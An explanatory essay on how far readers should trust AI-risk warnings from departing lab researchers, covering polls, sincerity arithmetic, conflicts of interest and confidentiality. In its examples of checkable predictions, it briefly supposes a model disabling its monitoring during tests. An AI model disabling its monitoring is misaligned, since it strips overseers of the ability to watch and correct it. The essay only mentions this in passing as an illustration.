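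### What polls say about trust in AI warnings

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people believe AI researchers who leave their companies. The nearest evidence comes from polls about AI companies, their leaders and outside experts.

In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. At least 47% must hold both views, so many people evidently fear AI without trusting the executives who warn about it.

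Americans trust independent experts more than AI companies. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey*, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology develops, while 43% trusted independent experts. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. University researchers, international bodies and nonprofit researchers were among the most trusted, although one in five people trusted nobody.

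A former employee doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. Ruth no longer answers to the company, but she learned much of what she knows there and may still own its shares. The polls don't show whether the public would treat her as an independent expert or as someone from the industry.

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. These figures can't show whether insiders' warnings change people's minds. If the warnings caused the rise among liberals, it is odd that they had no visible effect on conservatives, who could read the same news. Conservatives may trust the speakers less, or party politics may explain most of the change.

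A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show several thousand people the same warning and randomly tell each person that it came from a current employee, a former employee who gave up equity, a former employee who joined a rival, or a university scientist. They should ask separately whether the author is honest, whether the author is well informed, and how likely the danger is.

### How much a sacrifice should change a reader's mind

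A costly signal is good evidence of sincerity but much weaker evidence of danger. A calculation with invented numbers shows the difference.

Suppose 200 researchers leave and publish warnings, and half of them are sincere. Fifty of the 100 sincere researchers give up their equity, but only five of the 100 insincere ones do. A sincere researcher is then ten times as likely to give up equity as an insincere one. Of the 55 who give it up, 50 are sincere, so a reader who learns that one of these researchers gave up equity should raise their estimate that the researcher is sincere from 50% to about 91%.

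Now suppose the reader initially thought there was a 20% chance that the danger was real. Sincere warnings should be more common if the danger is real, because insiders will see more to alarm them, but honest people also raise false alarms. If sincere warnings are twice as likely when the danger is real, the reader's odds double from 1:4 to 2:4, which raises their belief in the danger to only about 33%.

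That calculation assumes the reader is certain the warning is sincere. If insincere warnings are equally likely whether or not the danger is real, they should leave the reader's estimate of the danger at 20%. A warning with a 50% chance of being sincere should then raise the estimate to about 27%, and one with a 91% chance should raise it to about 32%. So even if giving up a fortune raised the chance that the researcher was sincere from 50% to 91%, the reader's estimate would rise by only about five percentage points.

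Strong evidence can justify a much larger change in belief. Suppose the researcher published a test result that was ten times as likely if the danger were real as if it were not. A reader who had thought the danger 20% likely to be real should now think it about 71% likely, whether or not the researcher had sacrificed anything.

Assuming that sincere speakers are ten times as likely as insincere ones to give up equity is also generous in many cases. Everyone who resigns loses unvested equity, including people who are bored or have found a better job, and a new employer may make up the loss. Mills noted that other researchers who resigned over safety had presumably stayed until their shares vested. A sacrifice is stronger evidence of sincerity when the speaker could easily have avoided it. Daniel Kokotajlo could have signed OpenAI's agreement and kept his equity, and Coxon could have waited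 two months and published the same post.

### Shares, new jobs and other reasons for doubt

A warning from someone who still holds shares in the company is usually more believable, because it may cost that person money. Disclosing only "I own some shares" is not very useful, because the size of the holding matters. Shares worth 2% of a person's savings are unlikely to influence them much, but shares worth 80% could. Readers should also know whether the person can sell the shares. Selling them all would remove the person's stake in the company, but criticising the company would then no longer put their own money at risk.

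A job at a rival is a better reason for doubt, particularly about comparisons between companies. If Paul joins a competitor and writes that his old laboratory is the most careless in the industry, readers should want confirmation from somebody else. His new job matters much less to his claim about the March test, which could be checked against the logs. A general warning is more credible if it applies equally to the new employer.

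Rivalry can also distort what people sincerely believe. Coxon told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI" and of China, which could help justify pushing ahead. Someone who moves between laboratories may adopt their new colleagues' suspicions.

An investment fund, such as the one Leopold Aschenbrenner started after OpenAI fired him, creates a different conflict. A fund manager who owns shares in chipmakers profits if investors come to expect rapid progress in AI, so publishing a forecast of rapid progress may help the fund. The manager can fairly reply that betting on rapid progress shows he expects it. But the bet is little evidence that he believes AI is dangerous, because the same shares would rise if AI advanced quickly and turned out to be safe.

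#### Campaigning

Many scientists worry that they will lose credibility if they campaign. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues tested this by having Americans read a biography of an invented climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts (The Conversation, *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*). The posts represented six levels of advocacy (Eos, *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*).

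Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that Wilson lost credibility only when he supported building new nuclear power plants, and not when he discussed policy options, urged people to act or made one other specific recommendation. The sample of 1,235 included only about 200 people per post, so the experiment could have missed a small loss of credibility. Readers may also react differently to a scientist who campaigns for years than to one who writes a single post. Simon Donner, a scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, warned against treating it as a "green light" to say anything without considering the repercussions, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

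The nuclear result suggests people may object to a particular policy more than to advocacy itself. If so, Ruth could ask for greater care without much risk, but might lose some readers by demanding a permanent ban. Campaigning is poor evidence that she is insincere, because someone who believed her warning would probably campaign too, but it is a better reason to check whether she has left out inconvenient evidence.

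#### Old information and narrow jobs

People who leave a company can still report what happened while they were there, but their knowledge of its latest models quickly goes out of date. If Ruth left in March, she can't say from experience whether the model released in June is safe, but Paul can still say whether anyone ran the March test. Both should give the date when they last had access to the systems or records, so readers can tell which events came later.

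A narrow job limits what someone can usefully say, but it doesn't disqualify them from speaking. Ruth's work on cheaper training may have taught her a lot about how fast models are improving and nothing about how well the laboratory guards its model weights. Readers can believe what she says about the pace of improvement and look for other sources on security. A large laboratory divides its work among so many teams that few people below the executives see most of it. If only people with a complete view could speak, hardly anybody could criticise the executives' decisions.

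### Whether warnings advertise the product

A warning that an AI product might end the world can sound like a boast about how powerful it is. In a September 2026 Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, 26% thought AI leaders were warning about existential risk as a marketing stunt (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*).

This suspicion is most reasonable when an executive is raising money. Investors who hear that a laboratory's next model might be dangerous may conclude that it is ahead of its competitors. But frightening people is a risky way to attract customers. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) reports a consultancy executive's view that some chief executives are genuinely concerned, and adds that their warnings could backfire by encouraging voters to push for regulation. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI is now so advanced that development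 should pause. If the warnings helped to produce that figure, they worked very badly as advertising.

An executive might welcome regulation that smaller competitors can't afford, so it helps to look at what the speaker is asking for. A costly licence might suit a large laboratory, but a rule requiring it to publish its failed safety tests probably wouldn't. Saying that a model is astonishingly capable is also much better for sales than saying that nobody knows how to control it.

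The objection that warnings about AI are advertising is weaker against people who have left the company, and weaker still if they own no shares in it and want it to stop. Their warnings may help the company's reputation for powerful technology anyway, but that would be a side effect.

A warning that serves as advertising may still be true. Companies that sell burglar alarms have an obvious reason to talk about burglary, but burglaries do happen. A reader who thinks an executive is exaggerating should ignore the executive and look at the evidence, which would be worth examining even if no company had mentioned it.

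### How confidentiality makes warnings less believable

Confidentiality agreements can stop former employees from giving the details that would distinguish a serious charge from a vague complaint.

Suppose 100 researchers leave their laboratories with concerns about safety. Twenty have seen records of a serious failure, and the other 80 are just uneasy. If all of them could speak freely, the 20 would describe the records, and readers could take their accounts much more seriously than the rest. If confidentiality prevents this, all 100 may write letters saying only that they are "deeply concerned about safety". A reader who can't tell the letters apart should give each one a 20% chance of being based on a serious failure. Readers would then take the 20 researchers' warnings much too lightly, and might suspect the other 80 of withholding evidence they don't have.

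Specific claims are also risky for a liar, because someone may prove them false, so a dishonest speaker would often avoid giving a date, a test and a model. Honest researchers who are bound by confidentiality can't use such details to show that they are confident in their facts.

A company can publish the tests that its model passed while requiring former employees to stay silent about the ones the model failed. Readers should therefore be as cautious about a company's unsupported denial as about a former employee's unsupported charge.

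A hint such as "If you had seen what I have seen, you would be frightened" may be true, but it is a poor substitute for details, because an honest person with weak evidence could write it too. Paul can do better by asking a question based on public information, such as on what date the laboratory ran the biological weapons test that its policy requires. He should get a lawyer to check the wording, because even a question can imply an accusation. If the laboratory gives a date, reporters can ask to see the record. If it refuses, readers learn a little, though it may refuse only because it never discusses individual tests.

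### Ways to make a claim checkable

| | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public evidence | Field warnings based on published research | Omits what only insiders have seen |
| Stated confidence levels | Forecasts | Readers can't judge one forecast until its date arrives |
| Disclosure of interests | Doubts about sincerity | Readers don't know how much to discount |
| Corroboration by colleagues | Events that several people saw | Colleagues may share the same mistake |
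| Confidential review by a regulator | Charges that depend on secret records | Outsiders must trust the regulator |

Ruth should start with public evidence because she can use it without giving anything up or breaking a promise. She could write the whole argument without mentioning her old job, then add a separate section on what she learned there. If the argument fails without that section, readers should know that they are relying on her word.

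A departing researcher makes her forecast clearer by stating a confidence level, but a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years gives readers little to check in the meantime. She could add ten predictions about the next year, such as that a laboratory will report a model disabling its monitoring during a test. If she gives each an 80% chance, about eight should come true. If only four do, she was either very unlucky or overconfident, because with accurate estimates and independent predictions, four or fewer would come true less than 1% of the time. A good record would give readers some reason to trust her, but it wouldn't prove her right about the catastrophe, because someone who predicts next year's tests well may still predict the next decade poorly.

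Readers can easily overrate corroboration when the people giving warnings share the same information. If every sincere warning independently doubled the odds of danger, ten warnings would raise a reader's estimate from 20% to over 99%. Such an increase would be absurd if all ten people worked in the same building and had read the same memos. The support Coxon received from two colleagues has this limitation. A scientist at another laboratory who reached the same conclusion from different experiments would add far more support than another member of the same team.

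A colleague counts as a second witness to Paul's charge if they opened the test logs separately, but not if they heard about them from Paul. Journalists should ask each source how they know, and should look for people who have no reason to take Paul's side. Robertson's work supports this, because it found that disclosure was more useful to people who could also consult an unbiased adviser.

Confidential review suits Paul best. As with General Electric's internal study, a regulator could read the secret records and publish only a one-sentence finding on whether the laboratory ran the test before release. It could invite university researchers to take part, which might reassure the many people who trust them more than they trust the companies.

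A review could help Ruth support factual claims that depend on secret results. If she says an unreleased model disabled its monitoring in three tests, the reviewers could confirm it, and other scientists could then argue about what it means. The reviewers couldn't confirm her forecast, but they could say whether the results had changed their own forecasts.

The regulator would also have to work quickly. A finding about the March release would do little to protect anyone if the laboratory had already replaced that model twice.
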